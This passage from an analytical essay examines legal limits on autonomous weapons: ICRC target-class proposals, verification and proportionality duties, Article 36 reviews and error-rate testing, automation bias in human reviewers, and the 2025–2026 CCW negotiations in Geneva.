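| Warship far from other shipping | The crew surrenders | Yes |
| Tank in an empty desert | The crew surrenders, or herders arrive | Yes |
| Tank in an inhabited town | Civilians are close by | No, because civilians are present |
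| Bus carrying troops | The troops get off | No, because it is military only by use |
| Mountain pass | The front moves | No, because it is military only by location |
| School the enemy plans to occupy | The plan changes | No, because it is military only by purpose |
| Infantry | Soldiers surrender or suffer wounds | No, because the targets are people |

The proposals would also rule out Wood's drone, even if the only alternative were a bomb that killed more civilians. The ICRC accepts this drawback because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

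Wood is more optimistic, because soldiers have to signal surrender clearly and a machine can recognise raised hands or a dropped rifle. Wood cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns can already recognise signs of surrender. Wounded soldiers are harder, because an unconscious person can't signal. Wood points out that a pilot often couldn't recognise this either, and that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. The comparison is fair to the pilot, but it gives armies little reason to prefer weapons that can detect more.

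"By nature" is a less precise limit than it sounds, since Dinstein's list includes weapons laboratories as well as tanks. The limit makes recognition easier only if the class also has a distinctive shape or signal, as the ICRC's examples do. A treaty could restrict targets to objects that are military objectives by nature and have such a shape or signal.

The proposals apply only to weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Decision-support systems such as Maven, or Lavender as *+972 Magazine* described it, could still propose houses and people as targets, as long as a person decided whether to attack.

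### How long does the judgement stay valid?

The ICRC requires the person who activates an autonomous weapon to assess in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and period, and to allow for foreseeable changes. The commander in the valley must therefore consider who might drive in before four o'clock. If refugees start using the road at two, the judgement made at midnight no longer fits the situation, even if the launchers are still there.

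Military manuals also treat these judgements as temporary. According to Sari, the British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it.

Sari, a professor of international law, goes further and argues that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found one. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which means particular objects. Deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining legal status, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the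 one assessed. People can determine the legal status of a class before they launch the weapon, but the machine then has to do some or all of the remaining steps.

How much judgement this leaves to the machine depends on the weapon. Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Detecting the signal comes close to detecting what makes the radar a target, so little legal judgement is left to the machine.

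Sari contrasts this with a system modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns what its targets look like. The manufacturer says the pilot assigns each bomb a target. Sari supposes instead that an army sends such a weapon to search for two classes of target, air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. The weapon would have to recognise them by proxy features, rank those it found, divide its attacks among them and track each target until it struck. Its mistakes would depend on how well the proxies matched the legal facts in that area.

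This comparison is part of Sari's case against the ICRC's view that people can't delegate legal determinations to machines. If verification includes a legal determination about each object, and only the machine is there to make it, then either every autonomous weapon is unlawful or people can delegate part of the determination. Some scholars accept that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but the ICRC does not.

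The ICRC could reply that matching a radar signal is a technical task, because people have already decided what a match means. That argument works well for Harpy, but less well for a weapon that uses learned proxies where civilian vehicles look similar to its targets. The duty also requires only what is feasible. Sari notes that the drafters of Additional Protocol I rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly. A commander who has tested the weapon and checked the area may therefore have done enough. But if the weapon can send back a picture and there is time to look at it, looking is probably feasible.

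Proportionality causes a similar problem, because nobody can assess the harm around a target that the weapon hasn't found yet. Sari considers three responses. The weapon could send its data to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which Sari thinks current AI can't do well enough. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detected a possible risk to civilians. This would be safest, but Sari warns it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

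### Can a legal review certify an error rate?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers could use this review to check the recognition software before any commander relies on it. They would need an error rate that holds in places where nobody has tested the weapon.

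Suppose testers show the weapon 3,000 civilian vehicles and it wrongly selects none of them. By the calculation used earlier for the 21 failed decal tests, this is good evidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. But in a region with 20,000 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 wrong selections. For equally good evidence that the weapon would wrongly select no more than about one, the testers would need to show it about 60,000 civilian vehicles without it making a mistake.

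Even this assumes that the test vehicles resemble those in the region. If 2% of the region's 20,000 vehicles are a type of harvester that the testers never used, and the weapon selects half of them as targets, it will make 200 mistakes. Testing more vehicles would not have revealed this unless some of them were harvesters of that type. The enemy can also deliberately make conditions differ from those in the tests. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

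Reviewers could certify a classifier for a range of conditions, though they can't certify one error rate for every war. The approval might cover tanks in open country in daylight and exclude farmland at harvest time, much as a medicine is approved for particular uses. Commanders would then have to check whether an operation fell within those conditions, and get further tests if it did not. They would still have to decide whether a given attack was lawful.

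Retraining makes review harder. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), calls on states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets. In Ukraine, contractors sometimes retrained Maven's models overnight. An army that did the same with an autonomous weapon would have to review the new version overnight or use it unreviewed. Automated tests could check in that time whether the new version still performed well on old cases, but not whether it was safe in the setting that had made retraining necessary.

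### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who approves each strike might catch errors that tests can't rule out, but people sometimes add errors of their own. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed the airliner was a fighter jet descending towards them.

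The Vincennes's recorded data correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and associated it with a military code. The US Navy's investigators thought stress had probably led the crew to distort the data to fit what they expected. Writers on military robots often cite the case as an example of automation bias, in which the crew trusted the ship's Aegis combat system too much. The investigation suggests that the case is weak evidence of such bias, though it is strong evidence that people can misread correct data.

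A clearer example of trusting a wrong label comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing the jet's two airmen.

A 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, measured this tendency. Volunteers briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided which were which, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller in war.

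In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course on the software could make officers worse reviewers, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test a course.

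Wolf proposes that an assessment of the whole system should include the operator's detection rate, which is the share of the machine's wrong matches that the human reviewer catches. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a program marks 288 buildings, 198 of them wrongly. It assumes that the reviewer approves all 90 correct marks.

| Operator's detection rate | Wrong marks approved | Share of approved marks that are wrong |
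|---|---|---|
| 0% | 198 | 69% |
| 50% | 99 | 52% |
| 90% | about 20 | 18% |
| 99% | about 2 | 2% |

A reviewer who caught half of the machine's mistakes would still approve more civilian buildings than military ones. When most of the machine's marks are wrong, the reviewer has to be extremely good at catching errors.

Better software would leave fewer mistakes to catch, but people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Suppose reviewers miss a classifier's mistakes at the same rates. If half of the marks are wrong, about 6.5% of the approved marks will be wrong. If only 1% are wrong, about 0.3% of the approved marks will be. The better classifier is still much safer, but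 that figure would be 0.07% if reviewers still missed only 7% of the mistakes.

An army could measure the detection rate by secretly putting marks it knows are wrong into the reviewers' queue. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Reviewers would also encounter mistakes more often, which might keep them alert. But the army would need a safeguard to prevent attacks on test targets that reviewers mistakenly approve.

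Alertness doesn't help if the reviewer lacks the relevant facts. An officer who saw only an outdated record, like the one for the Minab school, would almost never catch the mistake.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

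The December 2025 draft contains much of the approach this section describes. Under it, states should limit the types of target a weapon can attack autonomously, as well as the duration, area and number of attacks. Real-time machine learning must not significantly change the weapon's mission without human intervention. States should also test weapons in realistic simulations and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Most of these measures are worded with "should", but the draft also prohibits using weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

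One clause would restrict the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC takes this to mean military objectives by nature, but the wording is ambiguous because "military object" isn't the Protocol's term. A state could argue that a bus full of soldiers is one. The dispute became less important when the draft that the group circulated in July 2026 omitted the restriction. The ICRC asked states to restore the restriction and add a ban on targeting people, but still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

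The drafts are also vague about what a person has to do. The June 2026 version, as Sari describes it, requires an appropriate level of human judgement and control but not constant direct control. It doesn't specify which parts of target selection a machine may perform. It could be read as allowing any division of work between people and machines that complies with the law, or as reserving some legal decisions for people in every case.

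The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists a further revised draft dated 3 September on its page for the talks. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to the chair's statement in a UN transcript, but states did not all agree on its purpose. Another UN transcript records Türkiye's view that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

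On 21 November 2026, the CCW's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 member states from agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the country had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons.

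Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss chair called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

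The experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Even a binding protocol could allow autonomous attacks on people, or on objects that are military only because of how they are used, unless the ICRC and its supporters get their two limits into the text.
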